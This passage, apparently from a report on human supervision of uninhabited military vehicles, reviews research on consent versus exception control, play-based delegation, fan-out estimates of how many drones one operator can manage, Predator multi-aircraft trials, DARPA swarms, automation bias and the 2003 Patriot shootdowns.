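The settings could also change without her. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo discuss adaptive automation, which raises or lowers the level of help in response to events, the operator's performance or bodily signs of strain. It could give the search software more authority when she is overloaded. Charles Billings and David Woods objected in 1994 that such changes could make a system less predictable, and an overloaded supervisor would have trouble noticing that her authority has changed. We would therefore let the software adjust how it searches but never who approves the missile.

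### Consent or exception

In this play, the vehicles search unless the supervisor objects (management by exception), but they use the weapon only if the supervisor approves (management by consent). The legal and moral reasons for requiring consent apply to the weapon, but comparing errors and delays supports the same settings for both tasks.

Suppose the software makes 100 proposals, 95 of them right. The supervisor is busy and fails to check one in five before the time to object runs out, but she correctly judges every proposal she checks. Under management by exception, one wrong proposal goes ahead unseen, on average. Under management by consent, no wrong proposal goes ahead, but 19 right ones wait until she is free. Management by exception is therefore better if one wrong action does less harm than 19 delays.

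For a search pattern, the delays usually do more harm than a wrong action. A wrong pattern wastes a few minutes over an empty field, while 19 delays would leave aircraft circling for much of the afternoon. For a missile, one wrong action may kill a family, while a delay usually means a lost opportunity. This comparison overstates the benefit of requiring the supervisor's consent, however, because it assumes that she examines each proposal. If she approves proposals in batches to clear her screen, wrong ones will go ahead even when the vehicles must wait for her consent.

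Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared the settings directly in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity*. Twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated aircraft in a target-finding task. Each used manual control, management by consent and management by exception. The software's advice was always correct for one group and correct 95 per cent of the time for the other. None of the participants knew beforehand how accurate it would be.

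Performance was clearly better under management by consent than under either alternative. The effects on perceived workload, perceived understanding of the situation and trust in the software depended on the number of aircraft and the accuracy of the advice. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) cite the experiment in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, to show that people could supervise fewer vehicles effectively when they had to do more by hand.

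Management by exception did less well than one might expect, given that it requires fewer inputs. Perhaps the deadline for objecting forces supervisors to keep checking for proposals, while those who give consent can deal with proposals when they are ready. If so, designers should be wary of giving every routine task to the software by exception. But 12 people are too few to settle the matter, and the balance between errors and delays in a simulated search for targets may differ from that in a border patrol. Designers should test the setting for each subtask before making it a default.

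### RoboFlag

The best-known test of plays used RoboFlag, a simulated game in which two teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments in which one person supervised up to eight robots against a team of equal size. Participants used a simple version of Playbook to call plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both, depending on the experiment.

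In the first experiment, the opposing team was unpredictably offensive or defensive. The delegation interface raised the mission success rate and shortened mission time. In the second experiment, people performed best when they could switch freely between plays and waypoints, though they reported a slightly higher workload. The extra work is understandable, because they also had to decide which to use for each order.

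The third experiment compared eight interfaces. Some restricted how abstract an order could be, and others restricted whether a play could go to one robot or to several, so the comparison covered two of Miller's three dimensions. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight.

This result is awkward for delegation, because armed forces want delegation most when there are many vehicles. It suggests that the freedom to adjust each robot has little value once the supervisor has no time to use it, so with a larger group, designers may do better to offer a few plays that work without adjustment. The comparison was between flexible and restricted interfaces, so it does not show that plays are useless with eight robots.

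Parasuraman and colleagues also built a computer model of the operator's tasks, and its workload predictions closely followed what participants reported. Such a model could help designers reject bad interfaces before recruiting anyone for a trial. The experiments used a game with fixed rules, in which losing a robot had no real consequences. They are good evidence that plays help people coordinate a small team against an opponent who changes tactics, but weaker evidence about aircraft over a real border, where the right play may not exist.

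### RoboLeader

A supervisor could give the whole mission to one robot that manages the rest, instead of giving a play to several robots. Young and Kott imagine a "chief robot" for a group guarding a building. It would receive the mission from a soldier, divide it into tasks such as patrolling the second floor, assign them, collect reports and revise the plan. The soldier would need to communicate with only one robot and could keep fighting alongside the platoon.

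Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Stubbs and others (2008) with a similar "robot proxy", which helped people plan and also supervised less capable exploration robots. People with the proxy performed better and had a more accurate idea of what the robots could do. The second finding is encouraging because an extra layer between the person and the robots could easily have hidden the robots' limits.

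Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes built the US Army Research Laboratory's RoboLeader, a software agent that monitored a simulated battlefield for events such as a newly blocked road and proposed new routes for a team of ground robots. The human operator could accept or change the routes. She also had to look for targets in the robots' video and do other tasks, as a soldier in a vehicle might.

In the first experiment, people supervised either four or eight robots. RoboLeader planned the routes and made no mistakes, and people still had to look at the pictures to find targets. Missions took about 13 per cent less time with RoboLeader than without it, but people did not find significantly more targets. They found fewer with eight robots than with four.

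In the second experiment in *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2012), Chen and Barnes made RoboLeader unreliable. People supervised four robots with its help, and it was right either 60 or 90 per cent of the time. For some people, most of its errors were false alarms, which called for unnecessary route changes. For others, most were misses, so they had to notice for themselves when a route needed changing. The type of error affected how well people found targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation, all of which required scanning the screen.

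A single reliability figure is therefore not enough to describe an agent. Two agents that are each right 90 per cent of the time can make different demands on the supervisor, because false alarms give her needless proposals to check, while misses force her to watch for events the agent should have reported. Buyers should ask for both error rates. People with better spatial ability also did better at the tasks that required scanning, so results from selected drone pilots may not apply to the soldiers who will use the system.

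In a later experiment by Chen and Barnes, participants had to surround a moving target with their robots. At every level of help from RoboLeader, they got better results than with manual control and reported a lower workload. The experiments make a good case for handing route planning to an agent. They do not test whether the same person could also oversee weapons, which would rely mostly on the judgement that RoboLeader left to the operator.

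### Speech, language models and new displays

In May 2012, researchers brought 13 of HFM-170's demonstrations to a workshop in Prague. According to NATO's *Supervisory Control of Multiple Uninhabited Systems* (2012), all of them dealt with positioning vehicles or observing. The report listed using weapons and marking targets among the topics that still needed attention.

Much of the newer work changes how the supervisor gives an order. In a 2025 project called GenSwarm, Wenkang Ji and colleagues had language models write the control code for a group of robots from a short written instruction, then ran the code in simulation and on real robots. The project showed that a sentence can set a group in motion, but it did not measure whether a tired supervisor would notice that the code did something other than what she meant. The Pentagon has yet to publish how often the software in its orchestrator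 challenge misinterprets spoken or typed orders.

A robot has to understand an order's words and also identify the objects they refer to. Young and Kott give the example of a soldier who tells his robots to watch "a shed in the back". The robots may not have mapped the yard yet, so they don't know where any shed is. A modern language model can parse the sentence easily, but it still has to work out which shed he means, or ask. The same problem arises with "the lorry by the bridge" when there are two lorries, and choosing the wrong one could be fatal.

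Plays offer a way to catch such mistakes. The software could turn a spoken order into a play with its blanks filled in, mark the lorry and the no-fly zones on the map, and wait for the supervisor to confirm. She would then have only a few specific entries to check. For a change of search area, the software could show the new area on the map and proceed unless she objected within 20 seconds. A useful trial would have the software misinterpret some orders on purpose, count how many of the errors she caught, and measure how much of the time saved by speaking she lost by checking.

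More measurements are available for displays. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a three-dimensional model of a building site that appears to float in front of a person wearing a headset. Small drones move through the model, and colours mark which walls they have finished inspecting. The operator can leave a drone to inspect by itself, change its route by moving waypoints, or fly it by hand. She can fly only one by hand at a time, while the others continue automatically or hold their position.

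Xu and colleagues tested whether six experienced pilots knew what was happening while they supervised up to 15 simulated drones. The pilots could control and supervise five to ten drones while keeping track of the situation. With more, they began to react to alerts instead of following the fleet. The software's authority had not changed, but the pilots had in effect moved from active supervision to management by exception.

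An earlier version of the display zoomed in on whichever drone the pilot selected, then turned the view and followed the drone. Pilots could take control more quickly but lost sight of the wider mission, so the final version moves the view more gently. The supervisor of the armed aircraft would face the same conflict. She needs a close view of the lorry to approve a strike properly, but while she looks at it, the other three aircraft are running by exception.

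## How many vehicles one person can supervise

While the supervisor studies one aircraft, the others run by themselves until they need her. The number she can manage depends on how long each aircraft can go without her and how much of her time it takes when it needs her. According to *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007), Olsen and Goodrich introduced measures of both for robots in 2003, and Olsen and Wood combined them into an estimate of how many robots one person could control.

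### Fan-out

Interaction time is the time a person must spend on one vehicle to bring it back to good performance. Neglect time is how long the vehicle then performs acceptably without attention. Fan-out, the estimated number of vehicles one person can manage at once, follows from these two times:

*Fan-out = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time*

Suppose each aircraft over the border takes 30 seconds of the supervisor's time, perhaps to receive a new search area, and then works well without her for 150 seconds. In those 150 seconds she can attend to five more aircraft at 30 seconds each, for a total of six. The formula gives the same answer: (30 + 150) ÷ 30 = 6.

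Fan-out depends only on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time. Halving the interaction time to 15 seconds raises the fan-out to 11, and so does doubling the neglect time to 300 seconds. A designer can therefore gain as much from a display that lets the operator give orders faster as from an aircraft that needs orders less often.

Six aircraft is an upper limit because, as Nehme and Cummings point out, the formula holds only if the supervisor answers every request at once, is never idle while a vehicle needs her, and always turns to the right vehicle. Six would also keep her busy for her whole shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. Each aircraft in the example takes up a sixth of her time, so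 four would keep her busy for 67 per cent of it and five for 83 per cent. The 70 per cent limit alone therefore reduces the number from six to four.

### Waiting

A vehicle that needs attention and does not get it has to wait, and meanwhile it performs badly or is in danger. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three kinds of wait:

- Interaction wait: the supervisor is already working on the problem, and the aircraft circles until she has found a new route for it.
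- Queue wait: she is busy with another aircraft, so this one has to wait its turn.
- Wait from loss of situation awareness: she has not realised that the aircraft needs her.

The interaction time already includes the interaction wait. Cummings and Mitchell add the other two to it:

*Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queue wait + wait from lost awareness) + 1*

If no aircraft has to wait, the formula again gives six. If each aircraft spends an average of 20 seconds in the queue, it gives 150 ÷ 50 + 1 = 4. If the supervisor also takes an average of 25 seconds to notice that an aircraft needs her, it gives 150 ÷ 75 + 1 = 3, half the original estimate.

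A 20-second wait in the queue is realistic. If the aircraft need her attention at random times, and the length of each interaction varies randomly around its average, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of 19 seconds with four aircraft. With six, the average wait is 43 seconds, which is longer than the average interaction. She would still be idle for almost a fifth of the time, because random requests bunch together and leave gaps.

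We would treat the revised formula as a rough penalty for slow service. An unnoticed problem wastes the supervisor's time, since Cummings and Mitchell recorded this kind of wait only when she was doing nothing else. But an aircraft in the queue waits because she is working on another one, and the formula has already counted that work as interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more cautious upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

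### Four simulated aircraft, and twelve missiles

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits by having 12 people each supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. The aircraft took off with their routes and targets already planned. Each supervisor had to change these plans when something unexpected happened and answer occasional questions from a simulated superior officer.

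Three people used each of four displays. The first listed the schedule as a table of text, and the second showed it as a coloured timeline. The third added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them. The fourth used management by exception, in which the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Everyone did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required new plans and one with 13.

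| Kind of wait | What the experimenters timed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | From selecting an aircraft with a problem to sending it a solution | 82 seconds |
| Queue | While the person finished with another aircraft | 35 seconds |
| Lost awareness | While an aircraft needed help and the person was doing nothing | 264 seconds |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. Some people forgot to arm and fire over a target and left the aircraft circling there. Others let an aircraft fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

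In the harder session, including waiting times lowered the estimated fan-out by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. Cuts of that size would reduce the six aircraft in our example to between about two and four. The drop was smallest with management by exception, which spared people the routine arming and firing, but they still had to notice when a route or schedule no longer made sense.

Surprisingly, people who used the display with suggestions became fixated on smoothing out busy periods that the software had predicted, and lost track of what the aircraft were doing at the time. In the harder session, they could not effectively control even their four aircraft.

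Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough. Every participant had four aircraft, so the experiment shows how far the simple formula overestimates capacity in this task, but not at what point adding another aircraft makes things worse.

An experiment by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, also published in *Human Factors* in 2007, came closer to doing that. They had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them to urgent new targets. Performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16, which suggests a limit above 12. The missiles flew themselves, and the supervisor mostly decided which one should go where, without having to watch a video feed from each for hours.

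Engineers still use fan-out to plan trials. Xu and colleagues used it to choose how many drones to give their pilots. In pilot studies, planning a new route took about 51 seconds and taking manual control took about 38. They expected each drone to need both actions 0.4 times every seven minutes, plus a five-second check after charging about every nine minutes. By our calculation, each drone would take up 9.4 per cent of the pilot's time, which gives a fan-out of between ten and eleven. The 70 per cent limit would reduce this to seven. In the study itself, pilots kept track of the situation with five to ten drones, so the method worked fairly well for a task with known events and measured times.

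### The range of work

A vehicle's attention demand is the share of the supervisor's time it takes up, which equals interaction time divided by the sum of interaction time and neglect time. Attention demand is the reciprocal of fan-out, so a supervisor who spends a sixth of her time on each aircraft can supervise six.

Attention demand alone is a misleading measure of progress, because the easiest way to lower it is to give the vehicles less to do. The NATO group HFM-170 therefore paired it with a second measure, the range of work the vehicles can do. Three hypothetical aircraft show why both measures are necessary.

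| What the aircraft can do | Interaction time | Neglect time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle a fixed point and film it | 10 seconds | 1,790 seconds | 180 |
| Search a network of roads and avoid no-fly zones | 30 seconds | 150 seconds | 6 |
| Search roads, follow a lorry through a town and report where it stops | 60 seconds | 120 seconds | 3 |

Fan-out does not measure how useful the vehicles are. One person can supervise 180 aircraft that just circle, or three that can follow a lorry, and a commander who needs to find a lorry would rather have the three. Better automation should reduce the attention needed for the same work, or widen the range of work possible with the same attention. A manufacturer's claim that one person can now control 50 drones is not evidence of either unless we know what the drones were doing.

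Attention demand is still useful for a mixed fleet, although the fan-out formula does not directly apply because it assumes identical vehicles. Suppose a supervisor has two aircraft that each take a sixth of her time, a ground robot that takes a third and a boat that takes a twelfth. Together they keep her busy 75 per cent of the time, already above the 70 per cent limit. This sum leaves out the time she needs to reorient herself when she switches vehicles, which Nehme and Cummings note can depend on the vehicles involved. In their simulations, replacing a uniform team with a mixed one could improve or reduce performance, depending largely on how much it changed the operator's busy time.

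### Four Predators under one pilot

The US Air Force tried to put one pilot in charge of four armed aircraft. According to *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006), testers began trying out the Air Force's Multi-Aircraft Control system over southern Nevada in September 2005. The system became operational in March 2006, and a crew used it for a first sortie over Iraq.

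The pilot could attack a target with one Predator while three others flew near static targets. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator, so four aircraft needed a crew of five at any one time. The "one to four" ratio applies only to the pilot.

Air Force testers spent six months on training and safety plans before the first flights with four aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. Pilots of the 15th Reconnaissance Squadron then trained on real missions over Iraq, starting with one or two aircraft. By July 2006 they had worked up to three, and they expected to reach four by January 2007. Lieutenant Colonel Kenneth Gates, the squadron's director of operations, said the system let them fly more sorties per pilot and per ground station, which were also in short supply.

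These advantages did not make it the normal way to fly. General Schwartz was still complaining in May 2009 that each Predator needed its own crew and station, SatNews reported. Aviation Week's *Tasking Tools Break “One Crew, One UAV” Paradigm* later said the Air Force had one ground station that could control up to four Predators, but that it was "seldom used operationally".

### Why the Air Force seldom used it

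The best evidence on the reasons comes from *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, a master's thesis by McGrogan and Schneider (2011) at the Air Force Institute of Technology. They built a computer model of a Predator pilot's workload and checked it with ten experienced pilots from the North Dakota Air National Guard, some of whom were proficient with the prototype station for four aircraft.

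The model scores each task for its demands on sight, hearing, thought and hand movements. When two tasks overlap, it adds a penalty for the conflict between them. For example, changing an aircraft's course scored 12 and a spoken message scored 4. The score for a pilot doing both at once was 23.3, because the conflict added 7.3 to the sum.

McGrogan and Schneider set the saturation threshold at 60, based on a simulation of 12 hours of a hard mission with one aircraft, such as following a vehicle or watching over a firefight. Pilots considered such work difficult but possible, and the score stayed below about 58 for 90 per cent of the time. McGrogan and Schneider then simulated shifts with one to four aircraft. In some shifts every aircraft did only quiet surveillance, and in others one aircraft also had about half an hour of hard work.

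| Aircraft per pilot | Time over the threshold, quiet shift | Time over the threshold, with one hard half-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 21.5% | 29.3% |

A pilot with four aircraft on a quiet shift was over the threshold about 21 per cent of the time, roughly twice as much as a pilot flying one aircraft on a hard mission. Two aircraft looked manageable even with a hard half-hour, but three looked manageable only if the whole shift stayed quiet.

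The percentages measure how much work the system requires. They probably overstate how often a real pilot would be overwhelmed, because the simulated pilot could not put off a routine message or ask a sensor operator to move an aircraft, as real pilots do. But when a pilot postpones work, the aircraft may miss what it was sent to film.

The thesis suggests why a system that worked in tests was hard to use in war. Nobody could predict which shifts would be quiet. Pilots said that most hard episodes began without warning during routine surveillance, for instance when a vehicle left the compound they were watching. Such an episode took a pilot's whole attention even with one aircraft. For routine surveillance, pilots moved waypoints with a trackball and keyboard, but to keep up with a moving target they used a stick and throttle and saw the aircraft respond a couple of seconds later.

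Each extra aircraft makes it more likely that a pilot will have a demanding task to handle. Suppose each Predator involves such a task 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. With four aircraft, at least one will involve a demanding task 34 per cent of the time, or about eight hours a day. Two or more will do so at once about 5 per cent of the time, or 75 minutes a day. McGrogan and Schneider found the workload of two simultaneous demanding tasks unrealistic for any pilot with more than one aircraft.

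The Air Force could keep a second pilot on call to take over some of the aircraft, and the prototype station had a seat for one. But a pilot normally gets a detailed briefing before taking over, and there is no time for this in an emergency. Paying pilots to stand by also cancels some of the staff savings that motivated giving one pilot several aircraft.

Even ordinary shift changes became a burden, because the outgoing pilot had to brief the incoming one on each aircraft in turn. In the model, these briefings took up about 20 per cent of the time with one aircraft and 40 per cent with four.

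Much of the remaining overload came from communication. Predator pilots had about half a dozen chat windows open and also talked by voice, because many people wanted something from the aircraft. When three chat messages arrived at once during a hard mission with one aircraft, the score rose to 106, and more than two thirds of that came from conflict between things the pilot had to read or watch. When McGrogan and Schneider removed all messages from one long simulation with four aircraft, the highest score fell by 622 points. A better autopilot would not have stopped the messages, but McGrogan and Schneider thought simpler control tasks could reduce the conflict when one arrived.

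### Later flights with a few aircraft

The U.S. Air Force's next plan, *RPA Vector* (2014), was more selective. It said that the usefulness of having one crew control several aircraft depended on the mission and the environment, and identified flights to and from the target area as a suitable case. Each flight might take several hours, during which little happens. A special workstation would let one crew watch several aircraft in transit while other crews stayed with those over a target. The ratio of aircraft to crews would no longer be fixed, because an aircraft could share a crew for the journey and have its own crew on arrival.

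The HFM-170 group's demonstrations included American flights under MUSCIT, a programme that developed control stations for one operator with several aircraft. Such flights expose a station to real weather and radio links, which a simulator may leave out. They can show that an arrangement works with a given number of aircraft, but they seldom show how many more the operator could have handled.

Grosvenor and colleagues describe another American programme, CODE, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. Some of its trials took place without communications or satellite navigation. An aircraft needs a long neglect time when communications are down, because it has to operate without instructions from its commander.

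On 6 December 2023, a single Air Force Special Operations Command crew controlled three Reapers, the Predator's larger successors (Roza, 2024, *AFSOC Flies 3 Reapers With One Crew In Shift Towards Near-Peer Conflict*). The test was modest. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, other stations handled take-off and landing, and the crew controlled all three aircraft for about 30 minutes, moving their circling patterns and making them climb and descend.

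The US Air Force is developing larger uninhabited wingmen, which it calls collaborative combat aircraft, to fly with crewed fighters and carry extra sensors or weapons. Defense Daily reported that Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, raised the idea of one to five of them for each next-generation crewed fighter. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* expects commanders on the ground as well as in the air, and proposes war games, large exercises and simulations to test how well they can direct these aircraft.

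Flights in 2025 used fewer vehicles. General Atomics, which makes the MQ-20 Avenger drone, reported that in October a pilot in an F-22 fighter had directed one Avenger over Nevada with a tablet in the cockpit. Boeing reported that one operator aboard an Australian radar aircraft had controlled two of its MQ-28 Ghost Bats in flight and a simulated third. Both flights are evidence that a person in one aircraft can send an order to another and get the right behaviour, but they don't show whether a fighter pilot can direct five.

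A fighter pilot can supervise fewer vehicles than someone on the ground because she also has to fly. Suppose her own aircraft takes 60 per cent of her time. If each wingman takes a sixth, as in the earlier example, she has enough time left for two. If she directed five, she could spend at most 8 per cent of her time on each, or about 29 seconds every six minutes. In combat, her own aircraft may take nearly all her attention when the wingmen have the most to do. They would then have to follow orders she gave beforehand, or someone on the ground or in a larger aircraft would have to direct them.

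The Pentagon's trials of software for mixed fleets might provide better figures, but the Pentagon has not yet released the number of vehicles per operator in its orchestrator challenge. The Swarm Forge strike of January 2026 involved four drones, and the video does not show how hard the operator was working.

### Over 100 robots in a training town

The highest figure from a field trial comes from OFFSET, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for groups of up to 250 small air and ground robots. Its exercises took place in mock towns where the US Army trains for urban combat. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes the fleet of one team, which designed its system for a single operator. The team hoped to bring at least 250 vehicles to the final exercise but brought 183 (139 small multi-rotor aircraft and 44 ground robots).

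Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the people who commanded this swarm. Each commander picked plays, the prepared plans described earlier, and could make small adjustments to them, much as a quarterback does in American football, according to Oregon State University, where Adams works. The commanders did not steer individual robots. Every ten minutes they reported their workload, stress and fatigue. In the final exercise they also wore sensors that measured bodily signs of strain. The researchers used these measurements to estimate five components of workload, which they combined into a total.

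The commander's estimated workload frequently crossed the threshold for overload. Adams said in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that each overload lasted only a few minutes and that the commander completed the missions, often in challenging temperatures and wind. On this evidence, Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 vehicles.

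We think the answer is right for the job they tested. A trained person can set more than 100 robots in motion and keep a mission going. But completing the mission is a loose standard. The commander may have missed things while overloaded, and 50 robots might have done just as well. A few minutes of overload matter little when the robots are looking for objects in an empty building, but could matter a great deal if one of them needs permission to fire.

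*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the work among people. A swarm operator turned the mission plan into tactics for the robots and reported to a commander, who followed events on the software but gave the swarm no direct orders. A "swarm health engineer" monitored the radio network and the condition of individual robots. An operations officer led the field staff who launched and maintained them. One person may supervise 100 robots in such a team, but only because other people monitor and maintain the robots.

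Adding robots can also create problems unrelated to attention. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* used simulation to work out how to deploy larger swarms from a cramped launch area without the vehicles getting in each other's way. Takeoff space may limit the useful size of a swarm before the commander's ability to supervise it does.

### From four to over 100

The figures from these trials differ mainly because the supervisors were doing different jobs.

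| Setting | Vehicles | The supervisor's job | What made it manageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porat and colleagues, camera work | Up to 3 | Managing the mission and the payload | Automation did the flying |
| Predator | 4 | Flying one aircraft in an attack and holding three nearby | Each aircraft had a sensor operator, and three were quiet |
| Xu and colleagues | 5 to 10 | Supervising inspection drones in simulation | The drones inspected by themselves between problems |
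| Cummings and Guerlain | 12 | Sending missiles to new targets | The missiles flew themselves |
| Porat and colleagues, health monitoring | Up to 15 | Checking that aircraft were working properly | Improved displays |
| OFFSET | Over 100 | Choosing and adjusting plays | One order went to many robots |

The number of aircraft an operator can supervise depends on her task. The same operator can supervise 15 aircraft when checking engine readings, but only three of the same aircraft when interpreting video.

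How many vehicles one person can supervise also depends on whether the vehicles coordinate among themselves. The fan-out formula assumes that each one needs separate attention. If robots coordinate, the supervisor can give an order to a group of 20 in the time she would need for one, so she can direct 100 robots as five groups. But when something goes wrong with a single robot, she has to deal with it individually. If each of the 100 needs her for 30 seconds once an hour, these interruptions alone will take up 83 per cent of her time. If each needs her only once in two hours, they will take up 42 per cent. Each aircraft in our border example needs her 20 times an hour, so nobody could supervise 100 of them one by one.

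Exceptions can also arrive together, which an average doesn't show. A jammer or a sudden storm may affect every vehicle in a group within a minute, and the supervisor then gains little from having been idle for most of the previous hour. A vehicle-to-supervisor ratio measured in calm conditions holds only in calm conditions. The Predator thesis is more useful than most demonstrations because McGrogan and Schneider deliberately disrupted some of the quiet shifts.

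The remaining difference is the standard of success. Neglect time lasts until performance drops below an acceptable level, and somebody has to decide what that level is. If a search aircraft is allowed to drift off its pattern for a few minutes, its neglect time might rise from 150 to 570 seconds, and the fan-out from 6 to 20, with no improvement in the software.

Losing a vehicle counts as failure in some missions but not in others. OFFSET teams chose inexpensive robots so they could afford many, and a swarm can finish its mission without some of them. But a Predator system of four aircraft, a ground station and a satellite link cost $20 million in 2009, and a crash could kill people on the ground. American civil aviation rules are stricter still and forbid one person to pilot more than one small uninhabited aircraft at a time without a waiver, as Grosvenor and colleagues note.

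For armed vehicles, the standard has to include a proper look at each target. Suppose, as before, that the supervisor needs two minutes to examine a proposed strike and that each aircraft proposes one every ten minutes. The fan-out is five, and the 70 per cent limit reduces it to three. She may be able to send 100 drones to search a valley, but if each starts finding targets at that rate, she can properly examine proposals from only three.

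## How supervisors lose track of what the automation is doing

Limiting a supervisor to three armed aircraft gives her two minutes to examine each proposed strike, but she may not use them. After a week in which all 50 proposals were correct, she may just glance at the label and press the button. She would still formally be in the loop, but the software would in effect be choosing the targets. We think this is the strongest objection to relying on a human in the loop, because giving her more authority or a second button would not make her examine the proposals more carefully.

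The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they think a machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave the operator the tasks they could not automate, which tend to be the hardest.

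### Attention fades when little happens

Bainbridge drew on experiments that Norman Mackworth ran in the 1940s. People watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. Within half an hour they began to miss more of the double steps. Bainbridge concluded that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on it for much longer than half an hour.

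Supervisors of uninhabited vehicles have to watch for whole shifts. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) ran a four-hour simulation in which a group of vehicles needed a person's input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted for almost half the time, and even four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of it. People can apparently still perform well if they return to the screen often enough, at least when the system alerts them that it needs input. Checking back in this way offers little protection when the software has misread a scene and raises no alert.

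### Understanding falls when the machine acts

Someone who is awake and watching the screen can still lose situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 using navigation problems. An expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, provided one of five levels of help, from none to full automation. Then it failed, and people had to solve the problems alone.

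After the automation failed, people who had relied on it fully took longer to decide than people who had worked by hand all along. They had taken in the basic facts about as well as the others, but understood less of what those facts meant. The loss of understanding was smaller at intermediate levels of automation, where people still had a part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mostly to people passively receiving an answer instead of actively working on the problem. They measured the delay in a laboratory task. Such a delay would matter a great deal to someone with ten seconds to stop a missile, but little to someone planning tomorrow's patrol.

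*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a follow-up experiment with 30 people, found that people performed best when the computer carried out the actions, as long as it worked. When it failed, the people it had relieved of those actions recovered less well. Awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer chose among the options, so awareness does not simply fall as automation rises. But supervisory control relies on the arrangement that hurt recovery, in which the machine does the detailed work. This is consistent with lost awareness causing most of the waiting when Cummings and Mitchell had people supervise four aircraft.

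### Approval becomes a reflex

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, looked for it in people watching four search-and-rescue drones. Participants watched recorded missions of about 90 seconds and answered questions about what had happened. The study included 78 crowd workers, who each saw one mission, and seven people with drone experience, who saw all five.

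In one mission, a drone misidentified an object on the ground as a person and began to track it. In another, a drone correctly detected mist and flew lower and slower. Crowd workers' understanding of the situation was 23 per cent correct when the drone was wrong and 62.5 per cent correct when it was right. Five of the seven experienced participants also accepted the drone's misidentification.

The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the missions differed in more than the drone's accuracy. In the mission with the false person, crowd workers complained far more often that objects in the video were hard to make out, so some of them may have been unable to see the mistake. Workers also checked less when two drones reported events at once, which is more worrying for anyone supervising several vehicles. With one event, more than 80 per cent of the crowd workers looked at the drone's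 video or said they wanted to. With two, only about 20 per cent looked at both videos.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to decisions about force. Participants in a simulated drone operation briefly saw images of enemies and allies, then decided from memory whether to fire at one of them. A robot then gave a randomly chosen recommendation. When this differed from their choice, people changed their minds more than half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. The participants were students and online volunteers. Much like a real supervisor whose video link has dropped, they could not look again, so they had some reason to defer to a robot that might have seen better.

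Neither experiment used trained military operators with current AI advice. The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 on oversight of the use of force is mostly policy reports and accident inquiries.

### The least practised person takes over

Unused skills deteriorate. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator normally takes over only when something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual when she has had the least practice. The first supervisors of an automated plant could rely on skills they had learned by running it by hand, but their successors lack that experience. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they give the operator the fewest chances to learn on the job.

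Supervisors may have little need for flying skill if nobody will ever fly the aircraft by hand, but they must stay able to judge what they see, such as whether a column of lorries looks like it is carrying troops or refugees. The US Army found that officers who ran its Patriot air-defence missiles had lost skills of this kind. After 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied", according to a 2003 briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

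### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

That briefing followed the invasion of Iraq, in which Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system, but its crew acts as a supervisor. Software detects and classifies objects in the sky, and the crew decides whether to let the system fire. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if the crew approves (level 5 on Sheridan's scale). In automatic mode, it fires unless somebody stops it (level 6). John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of work on Patriot, traces the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* (2017) to Safeguard, an older system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a mistaken shot would have mattered much less.

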